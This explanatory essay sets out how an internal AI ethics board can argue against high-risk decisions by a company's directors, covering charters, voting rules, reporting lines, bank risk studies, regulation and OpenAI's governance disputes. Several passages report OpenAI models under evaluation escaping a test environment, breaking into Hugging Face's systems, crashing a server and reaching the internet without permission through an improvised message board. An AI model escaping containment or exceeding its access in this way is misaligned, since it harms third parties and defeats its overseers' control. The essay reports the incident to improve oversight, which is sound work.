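# How an internal AI ethics board can argue against high-risk decisions by a company's board of directors

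## What an internal AI ethics board is and what the directors decide

An internal AI ethics board is a group of employees at an AI company whose task is to promote ethical conduct by the company. It may also be called a review committee, advisory group or council, and most such boards can only advise. The company's directors hold legal authority. They are a small group that sets strategy, oversees risk and can replace the chief executive. If an ethics board expects a planned product, contract or merger to harm people outside the company, the directors are the natural people to persuade, because they can stop a plan even when management (the chief executive and the other executives) wants it.

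*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) defines an ethics board as "a collective body intended to promote an organization's ethical behavior". This definition is broad enough to include a committee of staff, a panel of outside professors, and a separate legal entity under contract. It leaves open whether anyone has to follow the ethics board's recommendations.

The paper covers five questions: what the ethics board is responsible for, what legal form it has, who sits on it, how it makes decisions and what resources it gets. Schuett and colleagues suggest six possible responsibilities. An ethics board could advise the directors, oversee the release of models and research, support risk assessments, review the company's overall risk management, interpret its ethics principles, or serve as a contact for whistleblowers. As an adviser to the directors, it could "advocate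 against high-risk decisions" and call for a more prudent course.

The evidence for this design proposal is thin. Schuett and colleagues list options, reason about each and illustrate them with a few existing bodies, but they do not measure whether companies with an ethics board take fewer risks. They see an ethics board as one more "layer of defense" that mostly supports or duplicates other functions, and they attribute most of its value to its members. They do insist that procedural rules matter, because an ethics board may be unable to adopt a position if the quorum or required majority is too high, which biases it towards inaction.

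### What the directors do, and how they find things out

The directors of an AI company set its strategic priorities, answer for the oversight of risk, and can dismiss management, which is their strongest power over it. They tend to lack time. Schuett and colleagues point out that many directors work only part-time and rely on information from management. Management writes the papers for a meeting, chooses which problems reach the directors, and often has a stake in the proposal, so a director who reads only those papers will see the risk much as management does.

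This is the argument for an independent ally inside the company who is close to the facts and can give the directors a second account of them. Internal audit, the staff who check whether a company's controls work, can play this part. Schuett and colleagues suggest the ethics board as an additional source of assurance, under certain conditions. The ethics board needs a direct channel to the directors, ideally to a risk committee (a committee of directors that oversees risk). The directors need enough expertise to follow the argument and some means of acting on it, such as a chief risk officer who is accountable for the result. They also have to care, because the ethics board usually cannot make them follow its advice, and good advice will not do much if profits or prestige matter most to them.

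Directors can reverse only the choices that reach them, and events at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 show how much can happen without their knowledge. On 21 July the company disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the evaluation on 27 June and advised that there was no need to stop it. The group reports that the models, working as autonomous agents, crashed an internal server on 4 July, and that the company resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. Employees made these choices, and nobody outside the company knows whether the directors' own safety committee had heard of the earlier containment failures. OpenAI itself took a week to realise that its models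 were behind the attack, so management could not have told the directors before then.

### The decisions at stake

A high-risk decision is a choice about research, release, commercial strategy, partnership, funding or merger that could seriously harm people outside the company. Schuett and colleagues define risk in the standard way, as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. They concentrate on threats to the lives and physical safety of large groups, including improbable but very grave ones, and are less interested in risks to the company itself, such as lawsuits and bad press.

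Research priorities include how fast a company builds more capable models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, from August 2026, linked that pace to new safeguards. The company cited the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that a forthcoming model called Astra might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety policy. It paused some training and evaluation work, then restarted its largest training run on 28 August, according to Not For Private Gain. In such a case, an ethics board could argue for differential technological development, the principle that safety measures should advance at least as fast as the capabilities they are meant to contain.

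Astra is also an example of a release decision. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, confirmed the Critical rating. With the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. Schuett and colleagues treat deployment as the decisive moment and discuss oversight of releases under its own heading, apart from general advice to the directors. A company usually has options between a full release and none. It can keep a model on its own servers and check who its customers are, or release a smaller version first and watch for misuse.

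For commercial strategy, the best-known case is Google's reported decision, after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, to "recalibrate" the level of risk it would accept. This changed the company's standard for all its products, and an ethics board that reviews products one at a time could easily miss such a change.

Partnerships raise the question of how the partner will use the technology. OpenAI has a contract with the Pentagon, and Not For Private Gain has asked the company to reveal whether its safety committee reviewed the contract or had any input into it. Schuett and colleagues cite an older example, Google's work for the US Department of Defense on Project Maven, which used AI for drones.

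Raising money and merging can do harm more slowly. New owners who care more about profit can pull the company away from its original purpose, which management scholars call mission drift. Microsoft invested $13.8 billion in OpenAI and held 27 percent of its stock after the restructuring of October 2025, while the founding nonprofit kept 26 percent (Fortune, 2026). Google's purchase of DeepMind in 2014 put a research lab under a much larger commercial owner. These are probably the hardest decisions for an ethics board to oppose, because there is no dangerous system to point to when the directors vote.

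### Inside or outside the company

The members of an internal ethics board are employees, and the company controls the board's structure, activities and membership. As employees, the members have better access to information than an outside body does. They know whom to ask, hear about projects informally, and understand how the company works in practice. An outside body has to rely on public information and whatever the company chooses to share, so it takes longer to form a realistic picture.

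An internal ethics board is less independent than an external one. Employees who argue against a profitable plan are opposing people who influence their pay and careers, and Schuett and colleagues expect them to have less protection from repercussions than outsiders would. Reporting to the directors lets the ethics board get around management's version of events, but its members still work for management, which makes the board somewhat less of an independent ally.

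An internal body is also easy to dissolve, because senior management or the directors can do so at their discretion without breaking a contract. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported in February 2026 that the company had broken up a team it created in 2024 to promote its stated mission. The team's seven employees were moved elsewhere, and its leader became "chief futurist". The report doesn't suggest that the team had opposed a decision, so the case illustrates how easily a company can end such a group but isn't evidence of retaliation.

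Outside members do not by themselves make a body durable. In 2019 Google announced an external advisory council of eight people and closed it a week later, after protests over some of the appointments. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) also consists of outside researchers, whose stated role is to advise the company, pose questions and help define healthy interactions with AI. A separate legal existence makes an external body more durable. Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on disputes about posts on Facebook and Instagram, is set up this way. Meta pays money into a trust several years in advance, and the trust funds a company that contracts with the members. Schuett and colleagues expect few AI companies to copy the arrangement because they would give up control.

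### Why the advice rarely binds

A binding decision is one that the company is legally obliged to follow. An external ethics board can get the power to make binding decisions through a contract with the company, since two separate legal entities can make enforceable promises to each other. But if the company ignores a decision, the worst legal consequence is liability for breach of contract. The contract may also allow the directors to overrule the ethics board, for instance by a majority as large as the one behind its decision, and the law may restrict how much authority a company can hand over.

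An internal ethics board has no such contract. It is part of the company, and the people who would have to obey its rulings can rewrite its charter. Schuett and colleagues consider it "very difficult, if not impossible" to make its decisions legally binding. In 2023 they knew of only one ethics board, internal or external, with binding powers. It was Meta's, and it could bind the company on content moderation but not on research, mergers or the release of a model.

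An ethics board's influence then depends on management's goodwill if it works cooperatively, or on the directors' support if it takes an adversarial approach. Publicity and resignations can add non-legal pressure.

### Who advises and who decides at the large companies

OpenAI has the most elaborate arrangement on public record. Since October 2025 a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, has controlled a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company whose directors must balance the shareholders' interests with a stated public benefit and the interests of those affected. Three bodies share the work on safety. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, addressed all three in October 2026 as the holders of "oversight responsibility for safety at OpenAI". (The company had just fired the three writers, who worked on safety and alignment there. It says that they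 mishandled sensitive information, and they dispute this, as NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported.)

The Safety Advisory Group is OpenAI's closest equivalent to an internal ethics board, though its remit is narrower. Under the Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for deciding when a model is safe to release, the group determines which threats to consider, whether a model has crossed a capability threshold and whether the safeguards are sufficient. Not For Private Gain objects that a second policy, which OpenAI published in May 2026 to comply with Californian and European rules, does not assign the group these tasks. Breaching the second policy exposes the company to penalties under Californian law. The group's authority therefore seems to rest on a document that OpenAI wrote for itself and can revise.

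Korbak and colleagues name the Mission Advisory Council but do not describe it, and there appears to be no public account of its members or powers.

The members of the Safety and Security Committee are directors of the nonprofit, which makes it the sort of committee an ethics board would try to persuade, rather than an ethics board itself. It can require the company to reduce a risk, including by halting the release of a model, and it has formally asked for delays. The computer scientist Zico Kolter chairs it, and regulators in California and Delaware made his oversight a key part of the agreements that let OpenAI restructure, as Fortune (2025) reported. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who once led that work at OpenAI, to its board and to the committee. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, wrote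 that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. An ethics board with a serious warning would therefore have at least one listener on the committee who already believes the danger is real.

The committee has a right of approval over company actions "relating to safety and security", but OpenAI has not said how it interprets those words, so outsiders cannot tell whether a military contract or a merger would count. Not For Private Gain also found no public evidence of staff who help the committee's part-time members with oversight. The nonprofit's board overlaps heavily with the company's. Until Christiano's appointment, Kolter was the only nonprofit director who did not also sit on the company's board. Christiano is now a non-voting observer on that board.

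| Company | Advisory body | Formal role | Who decides | As of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Judges threats, capability thresholds and safeguards | Management, subject to the Safety and Security Committee | September 2026 |
| OpenAI | Mission Advisory Council | No public description | No public description | October 2026 |
| OpenAI | Expert Council on Well-Being and AI | Outside experts advise and pose questions | The company | October 2025 |
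| Google DeepMind | Institutional Review Committee | Oversees the human rights policy | Management, under the directors of the parent company, Alphabet | 2023 |
| Microsoft | AETHER Committee | Advises the company's leadership on AI | Management, under Microsoft's directors | 2023 |

The entries for Google DeepMind and Microsoft are based on Schuett and colleagues, and either company may have reorganized its committees since 2023. DeepMind's committee appeared to consist of staff who served on it alongside their main jobs, and it played a key role in the release of AlphaFold, a system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Microsoft's committee had about twenty members and regularly invited engineers into its working groups. Schuett and colleagues do not mention an ethics board at Anthropic.

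## Securing a mandate and a direct line to the directors

The law gives an internal ethics board no powers of its own, so its standing depends on its charter, the document that sets out its tasks, members and procedures. If management issues the charter, management can rewrite it within a week of an unwelcome objection (a formal, written statement asking the directors to drop, delay or attach conditions to a decision). If the directors adopt it by resolution, an executive who wants to weaken it has to ask them and explain why. The drawback is that part-time directors may take months to approve even a small change.

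### Members, money and staff

Schuett and colleagues suggest that a formation committee should often choose the first members, because the job takes time and expertise and a bad choice at the start can make the ethics board fail. Meta used such a committee for its Oversight Board. At Axon, which makes tasers and police cameras, the directors picked the members of an outside ethics board. For later vacancies, an ethics board that fills its own seats is more independent, since a company that picks every new member can change the ethics board's direction over a few years. This works less well inside a company, which still controls the pool of candidates by deciding whom it employs. A group that chooses its own successors may also drift towards a single outlook, which makes it easy for directors to dismiss it as a faction. Letting the ethics board nominate new members and the directors confirm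 them, with no role for management, seems a fair compromise.

Removing an ethics board member should require a special majority and a special reason, such as a breach of the code of conduct. Schuett and colleagues would rule out removal over the substance of a member's decisions, so that a member can vote against a profitable plan and keep the seat. Members who also have a job at the company can still lose it, so they have to rely on employment law and protection from retaliation. A strict removal rule also makes it hard to remove a member who is merely bad at the work.

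Fixed terms ease that problem. Members of Meta's Oversight Board serve three-year terms and can renew twice. But renewal gives whoever grants it influence over members, and a member hoping for a second term may stop raising objections in the last months of the first. A single, longer term removes that influence, but experienced members have to leave when it ends.

Most of the ethics boards that Schuett and colleagues list have between ten and twenty members, and none of the external ones seems to require full-time work. Part-time members of an internal board keep their main jobs and their knowledge of the company's products. But their line managers still set their deadlines, so they will probably have very little time for the ethics board unless its charter reserves working hours for it.

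Ethics boards' budgets vary widely. Meta's Oversight Board has about $20 million a year, while Axon paid each member of its board $5,000 a year plus $5,000 per meeting. An outside organisation, the Policing Project, also did research for Axon's members and drafted their reports. An internal ethics board needs less because the company already pays its members' salaries, but it does need someone to write and enough money to commission an outside test or audit. Otherwise it has to argue from figures supplied by the team whose plan it opposes. If funding is annual, the company can punish an objection by cutting the next budget. Meta avoids this by paying several years ahead. The argument against a generous budget is that a company willing to open a model to outside auditors can hire them directly, so the ethics board may end up paying to check the same work twice.

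### How voting rules produce silence

The quorum is the minimum number of members who must be present for a vote. A simple calculation shows roughly how strongly a high quorum or majority favours inaction. Suppose an ethics board has ten members, each with an 80 percent chance of being able to attend at short notice. Each member present has a 70 percent chance of voting to object if the plan is bad, and a 30 percent chance if it is acceptable. Members decide independently.

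| Rule for adopting an objection | Chance of objecting to the bad plan | Chance of objecting to the acceptable plan |
|---|---|---|
| Quorum of six, majority of those present | 82% | 8% |
| Quorum of eight, majority of those present | 58% | 5% |
| Six of all ten members | 53% | 2% |
| Seven of all ten members | 29% | under 1% |

Moving from the top rule to the bottom one cuts the chance of an objection from 82 to 29 percent, even though the members' views stay the same. Most of the drop comes from absences, because when a rule counts all ten members, an absence has the same effect as a vote against objecting. If the objection fails, the directors hear nothing and may well take the silence for approval.

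The right-hand column supports a stricter rule. Under the most lenient rule, four members out of ten can commit the ethics board to an objection, and directors who learn this may give its objections less weight. The true figures would differ because real members persuade each other. A charter can keep the lenient rule and require every objection to include the vote count and any dissent, so that the directors can judge how much weight to give it.

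### Urgent meetings and written replies

Google's short-lived advisory council planned to meet four times a year, and Axon's ethics board met officially twice a year. In the OpenAI incident of summer 2026, only ten days passed between the responders' advice and the restart of cyber evaluations, so a quarterly meeting would probably have missed the whole episode. Meta's Oversight Board needs eight weeks' notice to meet in person but only two days to meet remotely, and it can waive the two days in an imminent emergency. An ethics board that can hold an urgent meeting only when the company asks for one is in a poor position, since the company may be the party that would rather not meet. If a single member can call a meeting over anything, though, busy colleagues will stop coming. Requiring two members to ask is a modest brake. (The charter also needs referral triggers, the rules on which plans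 must come to the ethics board and when.)

A right to a written reply obliges the directors to state whether they accept an objection and why. If they reject it, the ethics board at least learns which part of its case failed. Without this right, the directors can let an objection lapse by never discussing it. The reply should be due before the company carries out the decision, because a reply about a model already on sale is of little use.

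Company lawyers may resist this clause because a written exchange can become evidence in a lawsuit, and no wording will remove that worry. Directors may also sign boilerplate that management drafted for them. Requiring them to answer each stated reason helps prevent this.

### Four reporting lines

The fastest route for an objection is through the chief executive, who can change a plan the same day without a vote of the directors. This may settle most disagreements for an ethics board that works cooperatively. It fails when the chief executive sponsors the plan, because the chief executive then decides whether the directors see the objection, when they see it and how it is worded.

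A chief risk officer, who is responsible for risk across the whole company, can restate an ethical concern in the terms directors already use for other risks, and can follow up afterwards. But this line to the directors is only as independent as the officer. If the officer reports to the chief executive, the objection still goes through the chief executive, with the officer as an additional step. A list of risks to the company may also omit harms that fall entirely on outsiders.

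Schuett and colleagues prefer that the ethics board report to a risk committee. A few directors with some expertise and a defined job will read a long document more carefully than a full board meeting will. But such a committee may only have the power to recommend, and it may include the people whose plans it reviews. When OpenAI set up its original Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, the chief executive, Sam Altman, was one of the four directors on it (OpenAI, 2024). Five of the company's technical and policy leaders also sat on the committee, which made recommendations to the full board. The present committee has different members and stronger powers, but an ethics board reporting to the original one would have been addressing management again.

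Writing to all the directors prevents any one person from withholding the message, and no director can later plausibly claim ignorance. The disadvantages are that the agenda is crowded, the chief executive will probably be present, and doing it often wears on everybody's patience. Schuett and colleagues also raise the bolder possibility that a company could let its ethics board appoint one or more of the directors, though few companies seem likely to agree to that.

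The ethics board should probably report to the risk committee in ordinary circumstances and copy every formal objection to all the directors. The chief executive should get a copy at the same time, because executives who feel ambushed tend to spend the meeting arguing about procedure.

### A regular slot, and time without management

A standing agenda item lets the ethics board report bad news in time the directors have already set aside at every regular meeting. Otherwise, it must request time from whoever draws up the agenda, and the request itself signals trouble. Schuett and colleagues also suggest that a member of the ethics board could attend the directors' meetings as a liaison, who would then hear about plans before they are settled. Standing items do become routine, and many shrink to a five-minute update. They are also infrequent if the committee rarely meets, so the ethics board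 still needs the right to raise urgent matters without waiting for one.

In a session without management, the directors meet with only the ethics board's chair. With executives present, an employee may hesitate to contradict the chief executive, and a director may hesitate to ask whether management left something out. Scheduling a session at every directors' meeting helps, because then holding one doesn't imply that anyone has done something wrong. The drawback is that nobody from management is there to correct factual mistakes, so the directors should take disputed facts back to management before they decide, without saying who raised them.

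### What the bank studies found

There seems to be no study of reporting lines for AI ethics boards. The closest evidence comes from banks, where the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008 tested the reporting lines of chief risk officers.

Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, recorded how American banks organised risk management in 2006 and compared their stock returns from July 2007 to December 2008. They studied 372 banks but could establish the risk officer's reporting line for only 85 large ones, whose stocks lost 26 percent on average. After adjusting for size, capital, lending and other features, they found that returns were 24 to 33 percentage points higher, depending on the model, where the risk officer reported to the directors, and 28 to 37 points lower where the officer reported to the chief executive.

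These effects are very large, but they come from only a few banks. Seven of the 85 banks had a risk officer who reported to the directors, and six had one who reported to the chief executive, so a couple of unusual banks could account for much of the result.

Having the risk officer among a bank's top executives made no detectable difference by itself to how the bank did in the crisis. In the main model, banks with a risk committee had returns 31 points lower, but each meeting the committee held in 2006 was associated with returns about 5 points higher. On those estimates, a committee had to meet seven times a year for the net association to be positive, and committees met about four times on average.

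In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2012) scored the strength of risk management at 72 large bank holding companies (the parent companies of banks) each year from 1995 to 2010. The score combined six facts: whether the company had a chief risk officer, whether that person was an executive officer, whether they were among the five best paid, how their pay compared with the chief executive's, whether the risk committee had an independent director with financial experience, and whether the committee met more often than average. It did not include the reporting line. Tail risk, the average loss on a company's worst 5 percent of trading days, was 4.7 percent. A score one standard deviation higher went with tail risk that was 5.4 percent lower in one model and 13.2 percent lower in another, a difference of between a quarter and two thirds of a percentage point.

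Neither study can establish that the arrangements caused the better results. Banks chose their own reporting lines, and a cautious bank may both listen to its risk officer and avoid bad mortgages. Aebi and colleagues measured governance before the crisis, so the crisis can't have produced the reporting lines, but they could not rule out a hidden common cause. Ellul and Yerramilli compared each company with itself over time, which removes the effect of any culture that stays constant, though a change in the appetite for risk could still affect both the score and the losses. They ran further statistical tests and concluded that such changes could not explain the whole pattern. But their data also give some support to the view that a lasting culture leads to both weak risk functions and heavy losses. Companies that lost heavily in the Russian crisis of 1998 had weaker risk functions over the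 following decade, and did not strengthen them more than other companies did.

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 allowed a better test by requiring listed American banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee of directors, and those with at least $50 billion to have a chief risk officer as well. In *Impact of risk oversight functions on bank risk*, Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues compared banks that the law forced to change with banks that already complied, and banks just above the $10 billion line with banks just below it. Their summary, *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023), reports that of 120 statistical tests, 83 percent found no significant effect, 14 percent found more risk and 3 percent found less. They had considered beforehand that a mandate might fail because banks could treat it as a nuisance, appoint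 people unable to catch serious problems, or feel safe enough to take more risk.

This is strong evidence that creating a risk committee or officer on somebody else's orders does little. A company that sets up an ethics board to satisfy critics resembles the reluctant banks more than the willing ones. The comparison concerned only whether the committee or officer existed, so it didn't test the reporting line. It is still reasonable to expect a direct line to the directors to help, but nobody has properly tested this.

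The bank results are also hard to apply to AI because all three studies measured losses or risk to the bank itself, which directors have good reason to care about, while an ethics board mostly argues about harm to outsiders. Even at banks, Aebi and colleagues found that having more independent directors did not improve performance in the crisis, and in some models was associated with worse performance. They suspect that directors had pushed for risks that shareholders liked at the time.

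### What California and the European Union require

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025). AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, has the full text as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The act's main governance duties apply to developers that had annual revenue above $500 million and have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. These developers must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk that describes the "internal governance practices" they use to put it into effect.

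The law does not require an ethics board or any particular reporting line. But a company that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's Attorney General can seek. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. An ethics board should therefore try to get its right of access to the risk committee written into the framework, so that management can no longer quietly ignore or delete it. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group seems to lack this protection, because the company left the group's tasks out of its legally required policy.

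A million dollars is a small sum for these companies, and their lawyers will want to keep the governance paragraph vague. The law also defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. The incident must involve a model assisting with weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. Most objections to a merger or a commercial strategy would fall outside this definition.

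Under the Labor Code section that FindLaw reproduces as of January 2026, SB 53 also requires a large developer to give staff an anonymous internal channel for reporting a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or a breach of the Act. The company must give the person who made a report monthly updates. It must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, leaving out any officer or director whom a report accuses of wrongdoing.

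This channel guarantees that a serious warning reaches the directors, but it may arrive three months late, and management normally sees it too. Only a "covered employee" can use it, meaning someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A lawyer or social scientist on the ethics board might not qualify. A charter that makes every member responsible for assessing that risk would probably help, though a court could consider the work members actually do rather than the charter's wording.

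Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) led the drafting of the relevant European text, the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. The European Commission says the chapter is relevant only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models. Following the Code is optional, because a company can show in other ways that it complies with the EU's AI Act. The duties underlying the Code applied from 2 August 2025, and according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission could begin enforcing them on 2 August 2026.

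The *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, shows how a company might apply the chapter. It draws mainly on the Code, and its part on risk responsibility covers defining responsibilities, allocating appropriate resources and promoting a healthy risk culture. An ethics board at a company that uses such a framework can ask for a named role among the defined responsibilities and a budget among the allocated resources.

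### A model clause

A charter for an ethics board of ten members might read:

> The directors appoint each member of the ethics board for a single four-year term, from candidates the ethics board nominates. They may remove a member only for serious misconduct, by a two-thirds vote, and never for advice given. They set the ethics board's budget three years ahead. Six members form a quorum, and a majority of those present may adopt an objection. Any two members may call a meeting on 24 hours' notice. The ethics board sends each objection, with the vote and any dissent, to the chair of the risk committee and copies it to every director and the chief executive. The ethics board's chair reports at each regular meeting of the risk committee, partly without management present. The directors answer each objection in writing, with reasons, within ten working days and before the company carries out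 the decision. Every member of the ethics board is responsible for assessing the risk of critical safety incidents. The company includes this clause in its published safety framework, and only the directors may amend it.

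## Learning of a decision in time and getting the facts

Even with a strong charter, an ethics board has to hear about plans early, because delay makes it harder for the company to agree to drop them. Suppose a product will cost $80 million to build and bring in $100 million. If the company drops it before spending anything, it gives up $20 million of profit. Once the company has spent the $80 million, dropping the product gives up the full $100 million, so the same warning has to justify losing five times as much money. This is true even if the directors correctly ignore the money already spent. Announcing the product makes it harder still to drop, because partners may claim damages and the chief executive has to back down in public.

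A close launch date also leaves less time to find evidence. OpenAI's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework was GPT-4o in 2024. Testers compressed the evaluations into one week despite complaints from employees, according to the Sun Journal. Anyone who wanted to object had to rely on what the testers found in that week.

Companies do sometimes hold back a release at a late stage. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI was still delaying the release of Astra in late August 2026. But by then its models had broken into another company's systems, and an ethics board can't count on a scandal happening before the launch.

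A plan can also reach the ethics board too early, when it is two pages long and nobody has tested anything. Management should therefore refer a large plan twice, once when it first asks for money and again when test results exist but the company can still change course.

### Referral triggers

If a company has no fixed rules for which plans must go to the ethics board, management decides case by case, and the people deciding are often the ones who want the plan to go ahead.

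| Referral trigger | Example of a rule | When management must refer | How a team might avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold | A model comes close to a level that the safety policy treats as dangerous, even if only staff will use it | At the first such test result, and again 60 days before release | Test late, or test a weaker version |
| Contract type | Military, police or intelligence work, or any contract that lets a partner run an unreleased model | Before the company bids or sends a draft | Sell through another firm |
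| Deal size | An investment or merger above $100 million, counting all deals with the same party in a year | Before the first offer | Split the deal among related parties |
| Change of safety policy | Any change that removes a test, a safeguard or a reviewer's task | 30 days before the change takes effect | Write a second, weaker policy and leave the first alone |

The capability trigger has to cover models that the company never releases. An internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release drove most of the Hugging Face attack, so a rule that applied only to releases would not have covered that model. Not For Private Gain points out that the Preparedness Framework covers models used internally, while the policy OpenAI published in May 2026 largely covers models it deploys externally.

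That second policy also shows why a policy trigger should cover new documents as well as amendments. The older framework provides for third parties to run evaluations and stress-test safeguards, while under the newer one OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input". The trigger should also cover inaction, so that a missed review date automatically sends the matter to the ethics board. OpenAI had said it would review the Preparedness Framework at least once a year and update it before any model reached critical capability. According to Not For Private Gain, the text dated from April 2025 and still lacked safeguards for critical models when the company rated Astra critical.

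Deal size is the easiest trigger for review to check, but it is probably the worst guide to harm, since a small pilot can expose more people to danger than a large purchase of office space. Teams may also be tempted to keep their plans just below a fixed threshold. A general rule covering "any decision that could seriously harm people outside the company" is harder to avoid, but a team can argue about its meaning for weeks. It seems best to use both specific triggers and a general rule, and to let any two members of the ethics board call in a plan for review when no specific trigger covers it.

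### Who certifies that no trigger applies

Most plans will meet none of the triggers, but someone has to confirm this for each plan. The project's leader knows the plan best but has the most to gain from skipping the review. The general counsel, the company's chief lawyer, can interpret the rule but works for management and may know only what the project's leader has told them.

A workable compromise is for the responsible executive to sign a one-page certificate that lists each trigger and the fact that rules it out. If the answer depends on a legal opinion, the lawyer who gave it should sign that part. The ethics board receives every certificate, and internal audit compares a sample with the company's launches and contracts. The company has to penalize signing a false certificate, or people will sign without checking the facts.

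Copies matter because people cannot challenge a claim they have not seen. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported a complaint by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to publishing. The group could make that complaint because the commitment was public, whereas outside groups cannot see an internal certificate kept in a project folder.

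Evasion tends to leave traces in ordinary records. A product already used by real customers may be labelled "pilot" or "preview", or a certificate may be dated after the launch. Several deals may fall slightly under the limit. The ethics board should ask about a quarter with many launches and no referrals, although the company may simply have had a quiet quarter. If someone gives a spoken assurance that another department has already cleared the plan, the ethics board should always call that department.

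### Two disputes over the Deployment Safety Board

Witnesses in *Musk v. Altman*, the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's claim that OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit mission, described problems with the Deployment Safety Board. This board, which OpenAI reportedly shared with Microsoft, reviewed models before release, a narrower job than an ethics board's. News accounts often merge two episodes that involved different models and people.

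Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that Microsoft deployed a version of GPT-4 in India through Bing before the Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it. She didn't think this model posed a huge risk, but she wanted OpenAI to set strong precedents for more powerful ones, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. Under questioning by OpenAI's lawyers, she also agreed that in her "speculative opinion" OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's firm, xAI.

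Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* gives further details from a New Yorker investigation. Microsoft reportedly ran the test without clearance and against OpenAI's advice. Tasha McCauley, then an OpenAI director, heard about it informally after a board meeting at which the chief executive, Sam Altman, had not mentioned it. According to the same account, Microsoft kept the test from OpenAI's leadership at the time, so Altman may not have known. Microsoft first denied that the Indian tests had used GPT-4, then confirmed it after the investigation appeared. A Microsoft spokesperson told Semafor that the company had also tested an older chat feature in India, starting in late 2020, but those trials are not evidence about GPT-4.

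The other episode took place inside OpenAI. Mira Murati, its former chief technology officer, testified that Sam Altman had told her the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the Deployment Safety Board. When asked whether he was telling the truth, she said no. *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words* (Peters, 2026) reported the testimony. The New Yorker identified the model as GPT-4 Turbo, according to *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her*.

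Accounts conflict on whether GPT-4 Turbo skipped the review. The Piedmont Exedra reported that Musk's lawyer asked an expert witness to assume that Altman had released it without one, but an assumption in a lawyer's question isn't evidence. According to a brief summary on the website Tokenfeed, Murati checked with Jason Kwon, the general counsel, and then made sure the model went through the Deployment Safety Board anyway. If that is right, the safeguard worked because one senior executive doubted what she had heard and checked it.

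Altman defended his honesty in general terms, telling the court, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson", according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*. When Musk's lawyer asked whether he was completely trustworthy, he answered "I believe so", as Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reported. Neither report includes a specific reply to Murati's account, and he may have misunderstood what the lawyers told him. The jury rejected Musk's lawsuit, as Tabios reported in *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), but the case was about OpenAI's shift away from its original nonprofit mission, so the verdict doesn't settle who was right about the review.

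For a test like the one in India, the contract with the partner should forbid any use of an unreleased model without written clearance, because an internal rule does not bind another company. The GPT-4 Turbo dispute would have been much easier to resolve if the legal department had sent its written opinion directly to the reviewers.

### Warnings that stopped halfway

Information can also fail to reach the top when nobody is hiding it. According to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident, an internal team saw an AI agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission in late May 2026. The responders who advised on 27 June against stopping the evaluation had also found the message board. When the server crashed a week later, the leaders in charge of detecting and responding to incidents still did not know about the message board or what it meant.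 They dealt with a compromised server, and evaluations resumed.

People in at least two parts of the company therefore knew the missing fact before the restart, and those in one part had known it for about six weeks. OpenAI published two accounts on 26 August that differ slightly on how serious this was. In the technical report, OpenAI writes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it writes that they "should have", and admits that weaknesses in escalation contributed to the incident. The first wording is compatible with bad luck, so an ethics board that read only the technical report would have missed that OpenAI conceded a fault.

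OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on which behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who can stop or restart a run. For the most severe automated alerts, responders are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. A referral rule can work the same way, with a plan counting as referred unless management can show within two working days that no trigger applies.

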